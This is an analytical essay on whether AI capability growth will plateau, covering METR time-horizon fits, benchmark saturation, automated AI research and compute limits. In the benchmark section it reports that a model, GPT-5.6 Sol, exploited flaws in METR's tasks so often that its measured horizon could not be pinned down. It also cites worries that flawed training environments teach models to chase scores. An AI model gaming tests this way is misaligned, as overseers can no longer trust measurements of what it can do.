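*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to the models and released results on 372. It classed 63 per cent of those as full solutions, or about 6 per cent of the problems posed. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, the kind of result a lucky search could most easily find. The low success rate does not indicate a plateau at human level, since people had not managed to solve any of these problems.

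### Work with no automatic check

Most intellectual work has no equivalent of Lean. A legal strategy or a research plan can look good but fail, and a grader who can't tell will reward it. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's attempts are right, and the grader accepts all of those and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Then only about one in six accepted answers is right, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan worries that a flaw in even one of Anthropic's thousands of training environments can teach a model to chase scores.

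Even so, the gains have carried over to some work of this kind. The index of freelance projects on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 per cent relies on human judges, who decide whether a client would accept the result. The best AI agent scored 2.5 per cent when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. That improvement is too large to come from a skill confined to mathematics and code, though developers may also have trained their models on similar projects. But it shows AI catching up with professionals rather than surpassing them, so it isn't evidence of whether progress will continue past that point.

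Human judgement could take such training some way beyond human level, because people can often recognise work better than their own. Progress would become harder once judges could no longer tell which of two superhuman answers was better. Real outcomes could then serve as the check, but outside areas like code, which a program can test in seconds, they are slow to arrive, and a clinical trial takes years.

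Replacing the transformer would not by itself solve this, since Mamba or a diffusion model would need the same feedback. If progress stopped for this reason, that would be closer to a hard limit than to lock-in. The exception would be an approach that learned much more from each piece of feedback. People become good doctors and managers after far fewer examples than AI systems use, which suggests that such an approach is possible. No rival tested so far comes close, however.

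## Whether capability trends can show a coming plateau

If AI were about to stop improving, one might hope to see progress slow first. The best-known measure of that progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

### The time horizon

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt its tasks, and uses their average time on successful attempts as the length of each task. Each model then makes six attempts at every task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

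chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

where β controls how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance on a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 16-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty, not working time, since models usually finish several times faster than people do.

METR then plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line:

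log(horizon) = a + b × release date

A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For models from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of that speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025.

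### A curve that had already bent

METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, because it sees no sign of growth slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, did fit one. They took the 15 models that METR counted as leading, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and used a sigmoid, or logistic curve:

horizon = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (date − midpoint)))

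The horizon grows almost exponentially at first, reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and then levels off. The best fit put the midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Leading models at the midpoint had horizons of about 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

Their second model treats a system's ability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

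Here "base" is the quality of the underlying language model, "reasoning" is what training it to reason at length adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. When each part follows its own sigmoid, the base curve's midpoint falls on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's on 6 June 2026. In this model, base models were already levelling off when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total rising.

Ge and colleagues also prove, more generally, that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last midpoint. In between, its growth slows each time a component levels off. With five similar components, growth falls to about four-fifths of its original rate, then three-fifths, and so on. Steady exponential growth therefore requires a supply of new components. The measured trend has sped up since 2023, which fits this account if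 reasoning was such a component. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024.

These are the average squared errors for each curve. The longest horizon in the data was under three hours, so the units must be squared minutes. The last column gives the square root of each error.

| Curve | Average squared error | Typical miss |
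|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid appears to fit far better than the exponential, but Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted by minimising different quantities. They also measured the errors on the same 15 models they had used to fit the curves, and their combined model has more adjustable parameters than METR's. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are.

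The comparison is unfair because METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the single sigmoid to the horizon itself and then scored every curve by its squared error in minutes. Overestimating GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon by a factor of two adds only 29 to the total squared error, while a 10 per cent error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon adds 299. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models.

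A logarithmic scale suits these data better because the uncertainty grows in proportion to the time horizon. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so both horizons could be wrong by a factor of about two either way. The exponential's total error across the 15 models is about what a single miss of 71 minutes would produce, which is well within the uncertainty about the newest model alone.

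### What later models scored

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons in METR's data file as of October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
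| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The single sigmoid failed within about three months. METR's revised tasks raise some estimates, GPT-5's by 55 per cent, but raising the sigmoid's 200-minute ceiling by the same percentage gives only about 5.2 hours, and the whole interval for Mythos Preview is above that.

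The combined model held up longer because it matches METR's original exponential until July 2026 and flattens only after that. Doubling every seven months, 173 minutes in November 2025 would have grown to about 6.4 hours by July 2026, so both forecasts were probably too low.

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new test that adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, Cotra had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*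 that this forecast was much too low.

Astral Codex Ten puts the Ge study at the top of a list of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. The list also includes United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would level off and energy forecasts that the growth of solar power would level off. It doesn't include forecasts that missed a real plateau, such as Intel's mistaken expectation that the Pentium 4 would reach 10 gigahertz.

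### How a ceiling stays hidden

The Ge study went wrong in a way that is hard to avoid, because a logistic curve is nearly identical to an exponential until it gets close to its ceiling. The exponential it starts out as is

exponential = ceiling × e^(speed × (date − midpoint))

Dividing the logistic by this gives

logistic ÷ exponential = 1 − logistic ÷ ceiling

So at a fraction f of its ceiling, the logistic is a fraction f below the exponential. At 10 per cent of the ceiling the gap is 10 per cent, and at half the ceiling it is a single doubling. Suppose the ceiling is 160 hours, about a working month, and the horizon starts out doubling every 129 days, METR's fit for models since 2023:

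| Share of ceiling reached | Horizon with the ceiling | Horizon without it | Time from midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 hours | 1.6 hours | 28 months before |
| 10% | 16 hours | 18 hours | 13 months before |
| 25% | 40 hours | 53 hours | 7 months before |
| 50% | 80 hours | 160 hours | At the midpoint |
| 75% | 120 hours | 480 hours | 7 months after |
| 90% | 144 hours | 1,440 hours | 13 months after |

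METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from about half the estimate to about three times it. A measurement that imprecise could not distinguish 16 hours from 18. Even halfway to the ceiling, at 80 hours, an interval of the same proportions would run from 39 to 253 hours and still include the 160 hours predicted by the exponential. A single measurement would not rule out the exponential until about 110 hours, more than two-thirds of the way to the ceiling.

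Comparing models with each other works better than this, because some errors affect all of them alike. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested.

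In the example, the doubling time would lengthen from 4.2 months to 8.5 months by the midpoint. Detecting that slowdown would require scores from several leading models released within a short period, and those scores are uneven. GPT-5.4 came out a month after Claude Opus 4.6 and had less than half its horizon, but that difference doesn't indicate a plateau.

The same problem explains how METR could disagree with Ge and colleagues about the midpoint. METR's original paper estimated that it was far in the future, while Ge and colleagues, using a few more models and a different fitting method, found that it had already passed. METR warns that when the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, small differences in them lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

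A real ceiling might also give less warning than a logistic does, as when processor clock speeds stalled in 2004.

### Tests that run out of hard questions

A test can also show a plateau that isn't there. Suppose every task in a test takes a person four hours, and β is 1. A model's score then depends on its horizon like this:

| Horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | 256 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
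| Score | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

Ability increases fourfold from each column to the next, but the score rises by 30, 30, 14 and then 4 points. Ability is growing exponentially, but the growth looks sigmoidal because scores level off near the test's maximum.

The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* points out that scores with a maximum of 100 per cent can't keep growing exponentially. One of its examples is GDPval, a test that compares AI's work with that of professionals. An exponential fitted to five GDPval scores would have passed 100 per cent around 21 April 2026. The essay is right that such charts are poor evidence of exponential progress, but it also treats the flattening as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. The table shows why that doesn't follow.

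The time horizon has no maximum, but METR can estimate it only if the test includes tasks that the model fails. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that easy and hard tasks together bracket a model's ability, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability, though the results looked roughly on trend.

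Cheating also makes capability trends harder to read. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's tasks so often that its measured time horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts. METR (2026) estimates 11.3 hours if they count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, but considers none of these figures robust. Progress since Mythos Preview would seem to have stalled by the first figure and to have accelerated sharply by the last.

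Longer tasks help, but how long they take people is less certain. In its January test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Faisal reports that the times in the new test are also mostly estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks were too low, steady progress would look like a slowdown.

### Other measures

One way around saturation is to combine many tests, so that harder ones still measure progress after models master the easy ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this, much as Ho and colleagues did with their 38 benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164, so Astra's two-point overall lead doesn't mean much.

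This index has not flattened either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the roughly twofold speed-up METR found at Anthropic also shows in the company's index scores. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, but even the low end is an acceleration.

The Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3 per cent, is closer to ordinary work. Because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, progress can be measured by converting them to odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Between October 2025 and November 2026 the best agent's odds rose 27-fold, from 0.026 (a score of 2.5 per cent) to 0.70, doubling every 2.7 months. At that rate the score would pass 90 per cent in about ten months and then have little room to rise. The index will therefore probably flatten within a year or two even if progress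 stays exactly as fast, and people may well mistake this for a plateau in capability.

The records are shorter and the results worse on tasks where success is harder to check. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress on the design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and models a year earlier were clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of employees.

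The most pessimistic comparison is by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used data from inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that, at 80 per cent reliability, Naam puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, and that the gap is widening. His comparison could understate progress if employees hand over harder tasks as the models improve. But if Naam is right, AI could level off on messy work while METR's chart kept rising.

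METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. That would matter for predicting a stall at human level, because a human-level system has to do most intellectual work, including work a program can't check.

### Why a curve bends

Even if a reliable measure did level off, and the best horizon stayed at 160 hours for three years, the chart would look the same whether developers had run out of money, lacked feedback on superhuman work, or were ignoring a better design. Spending is a particular problem because some of the improvement comes from spending more. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* notes that on one set of puzzles the top model cost $8.08 per attempt, while a lower-scoring rival cost $1.27. If budgets stopped growing, such scores could flatten even if the approach had not reached a limit.

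Astral Codex Ten advises understanding the process behind a trend. Engineers could work out from air and turbine temperatures why turbojets would top out near Mach 3, but they could not have learned this from past speed records alone. Nobody has a comparable calculation for intelligence. The Lindy rule can be used instead, but it estimates only how long a trend will last, not what will end it.

Lock-in is especially hard to detect from a capability trend, because it depends on a rival design that doesn't hold the record. METR's trend line follows the leading models, and nearly all of those are transformers. A design that is worse today but improving faster would not affect the line until it took the lead. In the 1980s, a chart of the sharpest computer monitor on sale would have shown only cathode-ray tubes, although the LCDs that later replaced them already existed.

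## AI systems as researchers who could find the next approach

Unlike a light-water reactor, a human-level AI system might design its own successor. How much this would shorten a stall depends on how much progress extra research brings and on what the system's owners set it to work on.

### The feedback model

Most models of automated research start from an equation that economists use for growth:

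growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a given quantity of compute can do. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace of improvement. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises.

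When people do the research, R depends on hiring. When AI does it, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress then speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

As an illustration rather than an estimate, take λ = 0.5 and β = 1, and let A start out growing at a rate of 100 per cent a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of (1 + t/2)², and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before:

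| Doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years it takes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.6 |

A doubles about five times in the first ten years and not quite twice in the next ten. After twenty years it is 121 times its starting value and still growing at 9 per cent a year, so diminishing returns alone slow progress but do not stop it.

Users might not see much difference, though. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate for recent software progress, a 121-fold gain would take less than three years. Spread over two decades, it could look much like a plateau, even if nobody had passed over a better approach.

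### How long the next approach would take

That equation treats all software improvements alike, but lock-in depends on whether the field finds a different approach. Suppose that at today's level of effort a successor arrives every nine years on average (the transformer's current age), and that automation multiplies the effort spent exploring rivals by ten. With λ = 0.5, the search goes √10, or about 3.2, times as fast, and the average wait falls to just under three years.

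For the wait to be twenty years instead, the search would have to run at 9/20 of today's speed, which requires only a fifth of today's exploration (0.45², or about 0.2). Because total research in this scenario is ten times today's, the share going to rival approaches would have to fall to about 2 per cent of its current level. If one research hour in ten goes to rivals today, it would have to fall to one in five hundred.

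| λ | Average wait if exploration grows tenfold | Share of effort on rivals that gives a twenty-year wait, relative to today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.1 years | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 2% |
| 1 | 0.9 years | 4.5% |

If extra researchers add little, then removing them costs little too, which is why the required cut is most extreme in the first row.

All of these numbers are invented except the transformer's age, and the real rate of arrival is unknown. The version of Lindy's law that counts work instead of years allows for that uncertainty. If the search runs 3.2 times as fast, twenty years contain as much progress as 63 years at today's pace, and the chance that no successor appears is 9 ÷ (9 + 63), or about 12 per cent, compared with 31 per cent without automation. If we knew that successors came every 2.8 years on average, the chance would be only about 0.1 per cent. Most of the 12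 per cent therefore comes from the possibility that a successor is far harder to find than we would guess from the transformer's nine years, in which case AI would stall even without lock-in.

A successor that needed new chips might take another four to six years to build after AI researchers found it, and those researchers couldn't make a factory work much faster.

### Waiting for chips

The most serious objection to these calculations is that AI research consists largely of experiments, which need compute. If the number of researchers grows tenfold and the number of chips stays the same, many researchers will have to wait to run their experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI, calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

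How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Economists describe that with

effective effort = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on labour and 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution. A low elasticity means that each input is nearly useless without the other. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, effective effort grows like this:

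| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | No limit |

In the top row, any number of AI researchers could at most double the effective effort.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their simpler model gave 2.58, well into the range where labour can replace compute. The estimate dropped to about zero when they measured research compute relative to the size of the leading models, assuming that useful experiments have to be nearly that large. The data cover only four companies and aren't enough to determine which model is right. The second may be more accurate for research into a successor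 to current approaches, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past changes showed their full benefit only at large scale.

The same dispute affects how to read the acceleration at Anthropic. METR's tentative estimate is that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to a different kind of compute, the chips that run experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

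software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

By this formula, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to double its pace with no extra chips, but only twice as much if it also doubled its chips. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy them more chips. After accounting for those extra chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI contributes less than half of the acceleration. If this is right, automated research will keep speeding up only as long as someone keeps paying for hardware.

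*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) offers a good reply, which is that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips can run more of them. If that compute fell sixfold a year, a test that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 170 next year and 28 the year after. This helps less if a rival approach has to beat the newest models at full size, because those models keep growing.

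In a plateau, however, the performance that a rival had to match might stop rising while chips kept getting cheaper. If chips kept improving at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, 1.5-fold a year, a full-scale test that cost $1 billion at the start of a stall would cost about $17 million ten years later. The compute objection is therefore a much better reason to expect a five-year stall than a twenty-year one.

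On 7 August OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with its Astra model, which provided a small, unplanned test of how easily research compute moves. Over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready. But those experiments were on other classes of the company's own models, so the episode doesn't show that researchers with spare chips would try a different approach.

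### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly against runaway progress in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a few steps that are hard to speed up can delay a whole process, and that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. In a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law (the doubling of chip density about every two years) took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

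This example is less discouraging than it sounds. When progress is steady, the growth of research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 7 per cent, a ratio of about 5. Ideas got harder to find, but each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of density. If denser chips had been able to do the research themselves, progress would have accelerated. The ratio may be lower for software. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would mean a gradual slowdown.

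Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They think it about 60 per cent likely that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten years into that time. The range includes both acceleration and slowdown, so these probabilities depend heavily on judgement.

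Their model also includes an upper limit on how efficient software can become on a given amount of hardware. Faster research would reach that limit sooner, and the boom could then end in a plateau. The plateau would be a hard limit for software on those chips, and it would count as lock-in only if the field also refused to build better chips.

Thorstad argues against explosive growth, and the argument is stronger for that purpose than as a case for a stall. The first illustration has the same diminishing returns Thorstad describes, yet A never stops growing. A successor could still be a single very hard idea, but it would have to be much harder than the transformer. In the second illustration, if the share of exploration stays the same, the wait stretches to twenty years only if the successor needs seven times as much research as is implied by the nine years.

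In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sorted the obstacles that could keep AI systems from designing better ones. Some are structural, such as diminishing returns or the absence of any path to better designs. Chalmers doubted that these would matter at human level, because fairly small differences in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, already lead to large differences in what people can design. Other obstacles are circumstantial, such as a war or a shortage of resources, or motivational, where the systems could design better ones but they or their owners choose not to.

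Lock-in fits best under motivation, though nobody would need to want a stall. Progress would stall if every company used its AI for more profitable work instead. A deliberate halt also fits under motivation. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

### Learning from the world

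Some research can't be hurried because feedback from the real world is slow. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing actual tasks inside organisations, and that this limits its speed. Cotra is more worried that companies will apply AI almost entirely to AI research and train it on internal work and simulations, where feedback is fast. Narayanan agrees that if skills learned in games transferred well to open-ended tasks, that would be strong evidence against a speed limit.

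The two could both be right about lock-in. AI researchers might quickly find anything whose value shows up in code or in a simulation, but miss an approach that needs years of experience with hospitals or factories before it overtakes the old one. Like Arthur's technology B, that approach would need early users, and extra research labour can't supply them.

### What AI already does in the laboratories

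OpenAI's figures show rapid progress on research tasks that someone has already defined. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, without anyone stepping in. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain could come from researchers learning what to delegate.

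The rates vary widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. The second figure matters for how fast a successor could spread, since a new approach would need a lot of that code. It also seems low given the reports that Claude moved Anthropic's software to AMD chips over a weekend. Perhaps translating working code is easier than writing new code.

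Agents are already a large part of OpenAI's research effort. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000. However, running time doesn't measure useful work, and interviewees complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

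Anthropic instead measures the share of research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, although Claude supplied some of the ratings.

These numbers are weak evidence of who chooses what to try. According to OpenAI's September report, people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal part of what the agents write. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. If choosing and judging took up a tenth of a project's time and AI did all the rest instantly, the project would go at most ten times faster.

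People may also be losing their lead in ideas. OpenAI's interviewees credited humans with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge.

Older tests found the same gap between short tasks and long ones. For METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* of 2024, 61 machine-learning experts and several AI agents attempted seven research problems. All of the agents beat the experts when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time and were ahead at eight hours. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 the data and code from published papers, without the method each paper had introduced, and asked it to invent one. The agent beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs. Today's models would presumably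 do better than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, but inventing a method is much closer to finding the next approach to AI than monitoring a training run is.

Lorica reports that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other things. Including models from other companies lowers the estimated speed-up from about 1.9 to 1.4 times.

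### Methods that AI has found

Automated searches have been improving neural networks for about a decade. These are some of the better-known results:

| Search | Year | What it found | How far from existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish (Google) | 2017 | A function that artificial neurons apply to their input | One component |
| Primer (Google) | 2021 | Changes that cut the cost of training one transformer fourfold | Small changes to the transformer |
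| AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | Faster code that cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent | Same model and chips |
| ASI-Arch | 2025 | 106 new designs for cheaper attention | Variations on a known family |
| DiscoRL (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | A learning rule that beat the best human-designed ones on Atari games | A new rule inside reinforcement learning |

Some of these matter in practice. Meta's Llama models use Swish, for example, although two researchers had already proposed the same function in 2016. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969 requires. So AI can improve on results that experts had left unchanged for decades, and it has since done so in mathematics on a much larger scale.

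None of the searches produced a successor to the transformer, but most weren't designed to find one. Each started from a known design and tried variations that a computer could score quickly. ASI-Arch had more freedom than most, since a language model proposed the designs, wrote the code and analysed 1,773 experiments. Its developers attributed about half of the ideas in its best designs to human papers and most of the rest to its own earlier results. They classed only about 7 per cent as original. ASI-Arch also worked with very small models, which are a poor guide to methods whose performance depends on scale.

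Of these, DiscoRL gives the most reason to hope that AI will leave established approaches. Its designers did not specify which quantities a learning rule should predict, and the rule it discovered predicts some that human-designed rules don't use. But they could test it on games with clear scores, and no comparable test exists for a new way of building general AI.

### Does automated research narrow the search?

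AI tools seem to have narrowed the range of topics scientists study so far. Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences and reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. As a group, however, the scientists who use AI cover about 5 per cent fewer topics. AI may draw people towards topics that already have plenty of data, but the comparison can't prove that, because ambitious scientists in crowded fields may be the first to adopt AI. The 5 per cent narrowing is also far smaller than the 98 per cent cut in the share of exploration that the second illustration requires.

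Language models' ideas are repetitive. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked a model for research ideas and recruited more than 100 researchers to write their own or review both sets. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones, but only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated were distinct. When the team later had 43 experts carry out some of the ideas, ratings fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones.

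In the growth equation, this kind of repetition corresponds to a low λ. A million copies of one model might search only slightly more widely than a thousand, because they would tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same ones. Developers can offset this by mixing different models or by asking for ideas unlike the earlier ones, though nobody has shown how well either method works for finding a new approach to AI.

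How developers train these systems may also narrow the search. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. A day of training can show that a refinement to the transformer works, while a new approach may look worse for years. AI researchers trained on quick scores would probably become much better at refining the transformer than at finding new approaches, even if nobody intended it.

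Automation also works against lock-in in some ways, because it makes unpopular ideas easier to try. Testing one used to take a person months and could damage their career. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, so one agent could work on an idea that is unlikely to succeed. A plateau would make this more attractive, since refining the current approach would no longer bring gains.

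Owners could still decide against exploration, but a twenty-year stall would require nearly all of them to do so. Suppose five equally large companies do all the exploring and four of them stop. Exploration's share of research would fall to 20 per cent of its former level, which is still ten times the share that gives a twenty-year wait. With ten times as much research overall as today, there would be twice as much exploration, and the average wait would be a little over six years.

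That calculation assumes that the fifth company's AI can look for a different approach. If every company's systems learned from the same papers and practised on the same kinds of quickly scored tasks, they could all neglect the same approach, even at a company that wanted an alternative. This seems a more plausible route to a long lock-in than all five companies refusing to look, because competition between them would not correct it. People with different training could, if companies still employed any to do research.

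## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

In an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, or human-level AI. The survey drew 475 responses from the AAAI community, 67 per cent of them from people working mainly in universities and 19 per cent from corporate researchers. About a fifth of the respondents were students.

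Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* treated this as a judgment about large language models, but "current AI approaches" is broader. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over half chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 per cent figure may be based on fewer than 475 people.

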